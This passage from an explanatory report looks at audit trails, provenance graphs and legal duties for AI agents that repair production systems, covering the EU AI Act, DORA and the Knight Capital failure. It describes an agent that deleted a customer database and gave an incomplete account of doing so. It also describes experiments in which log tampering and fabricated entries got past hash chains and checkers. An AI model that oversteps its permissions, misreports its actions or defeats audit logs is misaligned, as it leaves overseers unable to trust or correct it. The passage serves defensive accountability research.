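| Approval | The proposal and the dry-run result | Permission to restart copy 2 | M. Okafor |
| Action | The proposal and the permission | A restarted copy, with memory at 56% | repair-agent-07 |

An investigator can follow the links back from the restart to Okafor's permission, the model call and the readings. If the readings turn out to be faulty, the investigator can also follow the links forward to every other repair that relied on them.

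PROV allows a person to be responsible for an activity, but Souza and colleagues did not define a node for approvals. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) adds one. In its design, software refers high-impact actions to a person and records in the graph whether that person approved, modified or denied them.

The graph links the model call to the readings, which proves that they were in the prompt but not that they influenced the answer. If the prompt also contained the old note about January, the graph would link the note and the readings to the diagnosis in the same way. One of the five example queries in *PROV-AGENT* retrieves the reasoning behind a decision by looking up the model's response, so the accuracy of the result depends on how faithfully the model reported its reasoning.

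*PROV-AGENT* had a preliminary test at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where researchers are developing an automated process for a metal 3D printer. OpenAI's GPT-4o chooses how to print each layer, and each choice influences the next, so one mistake can spread through a print that can have thousands of layers. The live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was not finished, so the queries ran on an imitation of the planned workflow. The paper shows how to answer the five queries but gives no figures for accuracy or cost.

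### How a hash chain exposes an alteration

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has changed the trail since the events. Most of the proposals use a hash chain:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th record, and || joins two pieces of text end to end. H is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short value of fixed length. With a good hash function, changing a single letter gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same value. The library by Ojewale and colleagues uses the standard function SHA-256 and takes the word "GENESIS" as the value before the first record.

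Real hashes are too long to check by hand, so this example replaces H with simple arithmetic. Each record is a number, and each new hash is the last two digits of the sum of the record and 7 times the previous hash. The starting hash is 1. In this version, Okafor refuses the restart and the agent goes ahead anyway. Someone later changes the refusal, coded as 18, to an approval, coded as 19.

| Record | Code | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
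|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02, agent proposes restarting copy 2 | 42 | 49 | 49 |
| 14:06, Okafor refuses (changed to "approves") | 18 (changed to 19) | 61 | 62 |
| 14:08, copy 2 restarts | 55 | 82 | 89 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 62 for the second record, but the log contains 61. If the forger has changed the 61 to 62, the third hash no longer matches. If the forger replaces that too, the whole chain is consistent, and only someone who kept the original third hash, 82, elsewhere can detect the forgery.

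The latest hash therefore has to be stored where a forger can't change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, lets operators copy it to outside storage that accepts additions but no changes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) writes it to a blockchain at intervals. The interval matters because whoever controls the log can still rewrite everything recorded since the last copy was made.

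Deleting records from the end of the chain is harder to detect than altering one in the middle. If somebody deletes the last record, which describes the restart, the remaining hashes, 49 and 61, are still correct. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the trail, but replaying can reveal a deletion at the end only if the auditor gets the latest hash, or the number of records, from another source.

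A deposit doesn't help if an event never entered the log or if the record was false when it was written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log, then made the software falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

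### Who should write the record

A program that researchers call a harness connects the model to the outside world. It passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results and usually writes the log. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, finds that current agent frameworks log inconsistently, and proposes that the harness make an entry before and after each tool call, and another if the call fails. The model cannot reword such a log, but the team that runs the agent usually controls the harness, and a harness can have faults.

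Dai and colleagues found a logging fault in SWE-agent, a widely used research agent that accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault, or a similar one, affected 19 of 28 runs with one model, and each log looked complete. The researchers also examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

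Careful reading does not make up for this. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs and mixed the altered logs with the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

The successful method used a second log, written by software outside the harness. This log recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process started, and every file changed. A program then compared the two logs, treating anything found only in the outside log as an omission and anything found only in the harness's log as a fabrication or an alteration. In the strictest test, with the rules fixed before the runs began, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

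The researchers also tried to defeat their own method. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a passed one before the model or the log saw it, so the record of the model's messages showed the same false result. The record of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because a failed test ends with a different exit code. In another experiment, an AI model that knew the rules tried to get fabrications accepted. It never succeeded with new text, but all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the log succeeded until the researchers tightened the rule.

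An operator could still rewrite the outside log, so for one set of runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls. These matched the log exactly. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so nobody knows how well the comparison works over a day-long outage.

The system being changed can also keep a record, and for some facts that record is the best one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. Its policy requires a person to give permission before any email with an attachment is sent, naming the recipient and the file. For one such email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, and the mail gateway shows that the email was delivered. But the permission server, which another team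 runs, has no record of permission for that recipient and file. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim, although the agent's log alone would have suggested that somebody approved it.

Proving a claim such as "every restart was approved" is much harder than disproving it. Suppose a log that only the agent's team writes shows three restarts, all approved. The log would look the same if the harness had not recorded a fourth, unapproved restart. Zhao and colleagues prove formally that no sound rule can confirm the claim from that log, however well hashes and signatures protect it. An auditor needs a record from a point that every restart has to pass through.

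These results suggest how a sceptical auditor should choose between records.

| Fact in question | Record to prefer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's stated reason | The model's output, copied outside the harness | Whether it was the real reason |
| What the model read and wrote | The provider's copy or an outside log | Which part of the input mattered |
| What changed, and when | The log of the changed system | Who was using the account |
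| Who gave permission, and for what | A permission server or approval gate that the agent's team does not control | What the person understood |
| Whether the agent's log is complete | A comparison with the changed system's log | Actions that bypassed both |

The third row matters for PocketOS. Railway's log could show which token deleted the volume, but the token would not identify the Cursor agent, because anyone at PocketOS could use it. Giving each agent a separate identity, as Google requires, would help show which agent acted.

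### Storage, secrets and new model versions

A second log takes up space. In part of the *Hearsay* experiments, the outside log took up 2.78 times the space of the logs it checked. It needed at least 1.08 times, but two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. Storage is cheap, but somebody also has to search the logs. Ojewale and colleagues expect long-running systems to produce millions of records, which people can use only with software that summarises them and picks out anomalies.

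Sensitive content is a more serious problem. A repair agent reads customer records, configuration files and sometimes passwords, and a full log keeps a copy of all of them. In the PocketOS case, a complete transcript would probably have included the token used to delete the database, so anyone who could read the log could have reused it. OpenObserve, which makes monitoring software, points out that engineers usually need the prompt and the reply to debug a bad answer, and that these are also the sensitive part.

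Ojewale and colleagues propose storing hashes and shortened summaries by default, with pointers to fuller logs that have stricter access controls. A hash can later prove that a prompt is the original, but only if somebody has kept the prompt. An operator that wants to replay an agent's decisions therefore has to keep the sensitive text, at least for a time.

*aiAuthZ* offers a compromise by encrypting the content of each record and calculating the chain from a hash of the content together with the decision. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted content but keeps the rest, and the chain still passes verification. The operator can then show that it permitted a certain action at a certain time, but can no longer show what the agent had read. The retention period should therefore be long enough for slow failures to appear, such as the outage that Microsoft's July update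 caused four months later.

Logs also contain information about staff. Recording how long Okafor had the evidence open would help a forum judge the approval fairly, but a manager could use the same data to measure how fast Okafor works. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit trails to justify surveillance of workers, and want all access to the log to be recorded.

A provider may update a model without changing the name customers use for it, so the log should record both the version the agent requested and the exact version that answered. The instructions, the tools' descriptions and the documents the agent can search also need version numbers, since a change to any of them can change the diagnosis. The first version of *PROV-AGENT* recorded the model's name and settings, but only a name and an identifier for the agent itself.

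### Actions that cross several companies

The deletion at PocketOS involved four companies, and no single log would have covered all of it.

Even inside one company, logs can be hard to join. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes IT operations agents that each keep their own log, so an engineer has to combine several logs to follow one request. The usual remedy is to give the request an identifier and pass it along with every message. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, an email lacks this identifier, and the permission server has lost its records for the hour when the email was sent. In their view, nobody can decide whether the email broke the policy, because the lost records may have included the permission.

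Companies may also refuse to share their logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that they publish signed pointers, each giving a record's location, its hash and a few harmless details, such as the model version. Railway could have given PocketOS a pointer to its record of the deletion without revealing anything about other customers. If the dispute went to court, Railway could not swap the record for another, because the new record's hash would not match the one in the pointer. But a pointer does not oblige anyone to produce the record. The FAA's dispute with L3Harris was over access to network test logs, and cryptography would not have resolved it.

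It is also unclear who should maintain the combined trail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. That works when one company coordinates them, but at PocketOS the agent called another company's API.

### OpenTelemetry in late 2026

Logs from different tools would be easier to join if every tool used the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many monitoring products support, is writing a shared vocabulary for AI. Its basic unit is the span, one timed step in a larger operation. Each model call, tool call and agent run is a span, with details such as the provider, the model requested, the model that produced the response and the amount of text processed.

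The vocabulary has grown quickly. Over five versions, it added tool definitions, document searches and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools, according to the database company Greptime (2026). In June 2026 the project moved the AI conventions into a separate repository, which still had no official release on 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), published in November, still lists their overall status as "Development", the earliest of three grades of stability.

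Field names can still change. One version replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so an investigator whose logs span the change has to search for both. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* tells makers of older tools not to switch to newer names by default. This protects existing dashboards, but two tools in the same company may use different names for some time.

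The conventions also leave out much of what a forum would ask about. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that they serve developers who are debugging and do not yet cover authorisation records or evidence of approval. For the checkout restart, they would record the model and tool calls but have no standard place for Okafor's permission. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) adds that spans do not record how old a remembered fact is. That information would have mattered in Amazon's retail incident, where an AI tool based its advice on an outdated wiki page.

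A company can add its own fields for approvals and the age of documents. It should do so now if its agents already change production systems, since OpenTelemetry has announced no date for a stable version. But another company's software will need a translation to read those fields.

### Whether anyone has tested a trail on a real investigation

None of these proposals reports a test on a real investigation. The mortgage assistant and the email agent are invented, and Zhao and colleagues say they did not test their method. *Hearsay* comes closest, because eight of its fourteen tasks recreate types of failure from production incidents and it uncovered a fault in SWE-agent that nobody had planted. But its tasks were short sandbox exercises, and it tested whether a log was accurate, not whether the log led to the responsible person.

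The most complete real investigations so far are those by Anthropic and AISI into their own cyber tests. They contain little about approvals or waivers because both organisations already knew who had set up the tests.

As a first experiment, Zhao and colleagues suggest planting known violations in a complete set of records, removing some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict or correctly say that they cannot reach one. An operator could go further by testing investigators on its own past incidents. It could give one group the usual logs and another a trail that includes approvals and waivers, then ask both who allowed the agent to make the change. If the second group is neither faster nor more accurate, the trail adds storage costs and privacy risks without much benefit.

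## The EU AI Act's logging and oversight rules, and guidance for systems outside them

An operator can choose how much to record, and one that fears an embarrassing investigation has a reason to record little. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, removes that choice for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It requires automatic logs, human oversight and incident reports for these systems, and gives some of the people affected a right to an explanation.

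The Act divides these duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A company that builds an agent for its own use in the EU is both. The amended text (marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026) also covers providers outside the EU that sell AI systems there.

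As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Even when they do, they will not cover many agents that repair production systems.

### Which agents are high-risk

The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, not by how much it can change. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, border control, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The provider of a listed system may argue that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document that assessment and register the system.

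For infrastructure, the list covers only safety components. According to the law firm Steptoe, the areas are critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A large cloud data centre could count as critical digital infrastructure, so whether the list covers its repair agents depends on what "safety component" means.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed that term in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new Article 6(1a) excludes, among other things, systems that serve only non-safety aspects of "performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience", which is the kind of work most repair agents do.

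The agent that restarts an online shop's checkout servers is not high-risk, because Annex III does not list online shops and a bad restart loses the shop sales but doesn't endanger anyone.

An agent that disconnects power lines before they overheat is high-risk, because it protects people and property and works in the supply of electricity. The grid company's agent that restarts the billing website is not high-risk, and neither is the shop's agent. An agent that keeps the control room's servers running is harder to classify. Its provider may sell it as an efficiency tool, but under Article 6(1b) the exclusion for such tools does not apply if their failure would endanger health and safety. The agent is probably high-risk if a wrong restart could stop engineers from seeing an overloaded line.

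The grid company might also buy a general repair agent and give it a safety task that the vendor never intended. Article 25 then makes the grid company the provider. The vendor must hand over documentation, describe known failure modes and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A vendor can avoid these duties by including that sentence in its terms, and the grid company would then be responsible for a model it cannot examine.

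The bank's duties under the Act depend on what its agent changes. Annex III lists systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, so the scoring system is high-risk. An agent that maintains it has a different purpose and is not automatically high-risk, although EU rules on banks' IT risk still apply to it. Restarting the scoring server does not change the scoring, but replacing the scoring model or raising the score needed for a loan could be a substantial modification. *Article 12*, a page on artificialintelligenceact.eu that reproduces the law, defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the provider's duties, so a bank that bought its scoring system could become the provider because of a change its agent made overnight. If the agent also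 helps to score individual applicants, a regulator could reasonably treat it as part of the scoring system.

Judging by what the companies have published, neither the interruption at AWS nor the deletion at PocketOS involved a high-risk system. The category is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so an agent's power to cause an expensive outage or delete a car rental company's bookings does not bring it under the Act. Legislators had a good reason to limit the category, since a law that treated every server restart as high-risk would burden most of the software industry.

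### What a high-risk agent's records must contain

The table shows who has each duty and how much they need to know to fulfil it.

| Duty | Who has it | When | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | Builds it in before sale; it must work for the system's lifetime | What happened |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Provider | Supplies it with the system | How the system generally performs and how to interpret its output |
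| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider designs for it; deployer assigns people | While the system is in use | Enough to interpret, refuse or stop an action |
| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Both, for the logs they control | For at least six months | What happened |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Provider | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | Whether the system caused the harm, or probably did |
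| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | When an affected person asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

None of these duties expressly requires anyone to establish why a model produced a particular output.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events that help people recognise risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor it in use. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a station camera. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, presents a similar list as the minimum for every high-risk system, but the law does not require this. The provider of a grid agent therefore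 has to work out which events to record.

A sensible log for the power line agent would contain the temperature readings, the command and the time. Article 12 does not mention the agent's reasoning, the checks it skipped or protection against tampering. An agent's log could therefore meet the article's wording and still leave an investigator unable to tell whether the agent had reached evidence closure.

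*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The argument fits the checkout restart, where the time of M. Okafor's approval does not show what the prompt displayed. But the argument depends on a broad reading of "events relevant for" monitoring, and a provider could defend a narrower one.

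Article 13 may give buyers more information than they get now. The provider must state the system's accuracy and known risks in its instructions, and explain how to collect and interpret the system's logs. A company buying a high-risk repair agent could therefore expect the kind of performance figures that Google has not published for AI Operator. The instructions must also describe features that help explain the system's output, but only "where applicable".

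Under the six-month minimum for keeping logs, the records of Microsoft's July update would still have existed when it caused the outage four months later. If a fault stayed hidden for seven months, the records could already have been deleted.

### Oversight and automation bias

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An overseer of the power line agent could do all this by checking the line's temperature and refusing to disconnect it, without knowing how the model reached its proposal.

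A stop button is of little use against an action as fast as the deletion at PocketOS. A person has to intervene before such an action runs, at an approval gate. Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not generally require an approval gate. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

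Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) treat this as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight by law. Awareness may not change much. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. Article 14 also sets no minimum for what overseers must catch, so a provider could try to satisfy this requirement with a training slide. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, says that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." He notes that people may judge an AI's decisions badly, partly because it is not always clear how a model reached its result.

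The EU AI Act requires human oversight to be effective, which gives a regulator some room to ask for more. Oversight would be hard to call effective if evidence showed that reviewers miss most planted requests.

### A power cut and a death

Suppose a grid agent first sold in January 2028 disconnects a healthy power line by mistake that March, and a man who depends on a ventilator at home dies.

Suppose a grid company's AI agent may have caused a power cut in which someone died. The grid company must tell the agent's provider immediately. The provider must report to the national authority as soon as it establishes or suspects that the agent caused the death, and no later than ten days after either company learned of the incident. *Article 73*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows 15 days for most other serious incidents, but only two for a widespread infringement or a serious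 and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the power returned after an hour, the grid company could argue that the disruption was not irreversible, so the power cut might be reportable only because of the death.

To report, the provider needs evidence that the agent disconnected the line and that the power cut led to the death. The action log and the grid's records could supply evidence of the disconnection. The provider does not have to know why the agent thought the line was overheating.

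The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It needs at least a partial explanation of the incident, because the right correction depends on whether a sensor failed, the agent misread a working sensor or the instructions were wrong. During the investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Replaying the incident on a copy would comply with this rule, but replacing the model before saving the old version could destroy the evidence.

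Companies have had little help in applying Article 73. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September, eight weeks after the deadline. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that the duty binds only providers of high-risk systems. Nobody would therefore have had to report the loss of PocketOS's database under the article, even though it might count as serious harm to property.

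### Who can ask for an explanation

The dead man's family could not use the Act to demand an explanation from the grid company. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives people the right to an explanation of a decision that affects them if the deployer based it on a system listed in Annex III, but it excludes critical infrastructure systems. The decision must also have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, who must consider that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

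A person whose bank refuses a loan on the basis of a credit score would normally qualify for an explanation under Article 86. The bank must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Suppose an agent raised the minimum score from 600 to 640 on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the bank refused an applicant who had scored 620. The bank could explain that the applicant's score was below the minimum and identify the facts about the applicant that had lowered the score. The applicant might still not learn that an agent had raised the minimum the day before. It is doubtful whether Article 86 entitles the applicant to know why the agent raised it, because the agent changed the scoring system and did not decide on the loan.

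### When the duties start

Under the original Act, the rules for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation came into force a week before that date and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as the grid agent and the credit-scoring system, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

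Articles 73 and 86 are in Chapter IX, which the regulation did not postpone. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* dates the duty to report incidents from 2 August 2026, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, confirms that the Act's general starting date has not moved. But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The two articles are therefore probably in force formally but apply to no systems until December 2027. The Commission's timeline supports this reading, since it lists neither duty among those that authorities began to enforce in August.

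Older systems may remain exempt for longer, because the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, one unit sold in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they use comply. A provider could therefore gain from the exemption by launching its grid agent in November 2027. The exemption might not last, because vendors often replace the models inside their agents, and a new model could well be a significant change of design, though the regulation does not settle whether it is.

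The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Article 12 sets out the purposes of logs, and standards are supposed to supply the detailed specifications. A provider that follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. The July regulation's recitals attribute a heavier burden on companies than expected to "delayed preparation of standards" and call for the Commission to have supporting measures ready in due time. The regulation sets no separate date for a logging standard. A provider designing a grid agent now may have to choose its log format before a standard exists and change it later.

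### Powers over general-purpose models

The Commission already has powers over general-purpose AI models, such as Claude and GPT-6, which other companies build into their agents. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the models' providers, evaluate the models and restrict their sale. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine as 3% of turnover or €15 million.

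Providers of models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable models) must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

These powers cover the model and its provider, not the company that used the model to change a server. If an agent deleted another company's database, the Commission could use them to question Anthropic or OpenAI about the model, but not to obtain the customer's approval records or the hosting company's logs.

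The July regulation added a power that comes closer to Bovens's idea of a forum. When the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and the AI system built on it, the Commission's AI Office supervises that system. The office can order access to the system and explanations of it, require the company to keep documents, and question staff during an inspection. A company that refuses to answer can face daily penalties. But the office does not supervise critical infrastructure systems or certain systems from financial institutions, so national authorities still supervise the grid agent and probably the bank's scoring system. The office can enforce only the Act's duties, and few of them apply to an agent that restarts a shop's servers.

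### Singapore's guidance for every kind of agent

Guidance for agents outside the high-risk category has largely been voluntary advice from governments and researchers. In 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) quote the framework's main technical advice in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write.

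Under the framework, developers should give each agent only the tools it needs and enforce the limit through authentication and authorisation. Agents should also have identities, so that an organisation can "establish who holds accountability for each agent". The framework also warns that several agents working together can produce unpredictable results that spread from one system to another.

This advice applies whatever an agent's industry, so it covers the cases outside the EU's category. Limited permissions could have prevented the accidents at AWS and PocketOS, regardless of why the agents acted as they did.

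The Consensus includes a companion report on agents, which divides the work between the developer of an agent and the organisation that deploys it.

| Principle | Agent developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limit permissions to the current task and check access before each tool call | Require new authorisation for actions outside the agent's scope |
| Traceable identity | Issue credentials that prove who authorised the agent and for what | Manage the credentials and renew them when the agent or its model changes |
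| Auditability | Build logs of inputs, tool calls, outputs, results and reasoning | Protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts |
| Validated deployment | Build tests of how the agent behaves | Choose the autonomy level and the conditions for changing it |

Auditability in this sense means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during a task and afterwards. Bengio and colleagues want more than Article 12 requires, including a log of the plans an agent rejected and an interface where users can see what it did for them. They write that regulators are converging on automatic, tamper-evident logs. Guidance is moving that way, but Article 12 itself requires only that logs be automatic, not that they be tamper-evident.

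They also want reasoning traces to capture "the influence of retrieved information on decisions", but a trace may omit that influence, as with the old note about January's restart.

Another weakness of the division of work is that it leaves the logs with the deployer, whom an investigator may want to question after an accident.

### Guidance for industrial control systems

Some AI agents outside the EU can do physical damage. In December 2025 the US cyber agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from other allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as pumps, turbines and production lines. The guidance would suit an American grid company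 outside the EU Act's scope.

The agencies ask operators to understand how AI can fail, consider whether each use justifies the risk, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. They advise keeping a person involved in important decisions and keep people responsible for safety. They also see the difficulty of explaining an AI system's output as a reason to be cautious in using it.

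Under Article 86, a deployer explains a decision after making it. An operator that follows the agencies' advice might instead decide not to let an agent control a valve, because nobody can explain its choices well enough. Withholding control is safer when a change could injure someone, but the operator also gives up repairs that the agent would have made correctly.

### Whether the law should require an explanation

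One argument for a legal duty is that people affected by an AI system's decision often don't hold the evidence of how it was made. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that people who cannot see why an AI system decided against them cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision, and that companies may then use such systems without adequate scrutiny. A manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

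The same imbalance exists after a failed change to a production system, as in the dispute over Kiro. A duty to explain would also give companies a reason, before anything went wrong, to store the evidence and avoid agents whose actions they could not explain.

Existing rights to an explanation are narrower than this case suggests. AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to a similar right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Both rights protect people whom a company makes a decision about, so neither would require PocketOS's suppliers to explain a deleted database to the car rental companies.

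A more serious objection is that a company required to explain a decision can produce a plausible explanation without knowing what happened. The easiest way to meet a deadline is to ask the model, which may give an account as incomplete as the PocketOS agent's apology. A lawyer could turn that account into an explanation that an ordinary reader would find clear and meaningful. The recipient might then be worse off than with no explanation, because a convincing account discourages further questions.

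This objection is strong against a duty to state the model's motives, but much weaker against a duty to disclose facts that others can check. The bank can show the applicant's score and the minimum, and the log can show who or what changed the minimum and when. An auditor could compare these facts with the bank's records to check that the bank had not invented them.

A company can also test which inputs affected a decision. In a February 2025 judgment about credit scoring in Austria, the EU's Court of Justice suggested that an adequate explanation under the GDPR could tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank can find this out by rerunning the scoring system with a different income or address. An investigator can likewise rerun a repair agent with different inputs.

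A law on changes to production systems would therefore work better if it required the means to test an explanation, rather than an explanation alone. A provider would have to keep the agent's inputs and instructions, and access to the model version it used. Given the cost and the sensitive data, this would make sense only for changes that could do serious harm. Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not expressly require a provider to keep an old model version available, so a regulator could receive a complete log of the power cut in 2028 and still have no model to test the provider's explanation on.

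## Rules that make managers and boards answer for system changes

Most agents that repair servers fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Financial firms face other rules that apply to any change to their computer systems, whether a technician, a script or an AI agent makes it. These rules make managers and boards responsible, though they rarely know the software in detail. A 2012 failure that involved no AI shows how one of these rules worked in practice.

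### The server that Knight Capital missed

Knight Capital was a broker responsible for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a program called SMARS, spent 45 minutes buying and selling shares that nobody had ordered, and Knight lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the failure. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

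The fault was years old. SMARS split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer had all the shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg, if switched on, would have kept sending orders even after the customer had all the shares.

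In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. Its new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, or setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. When the new orders arrived on 1 August, the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. SMARS made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

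Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, one of Knight's own systems sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". These were warnings, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen did not display the limit and could not stop orders.

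Knight's first attempts at repair made the problem worse, because removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working activated Power Peg on those as well. An AI agent might well have proposed the same rollback.

### What the chief executive certified

An SEC rule required brokers with direct access to the market to have controls against erroneous orders. Each year, the broker's chief executive had to certify that its controls and procedures complied with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply.

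The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar error. The SEC still ruled the certificate defective, because having processes does not mean that the controls work.

Better wording in the chief executive's certification would not have helped much. Knight's first review under the rule had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Neither that review nor the later ones considered whether SMARS might malfunction. The written description of the controls left out important trading systems, and the chief executive knew before signing that staff were still adding to it.

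Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake at the market open and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send erroneous orders.

The SEC brought its order against the company, not the chief executive. In the first case under the rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013) and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The payment was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to check their servers. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure.

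### One agent's change under EU financial rules

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 5 gives the management body, usually the board, ultimate responsibility for IT risk and requires its members to keep their knowledge of that risk up to date. Article 9 requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to their IT systems in a controlled way. Article 17 requires them to log incidents, find and address the root causes, and inform the board of major incidents.

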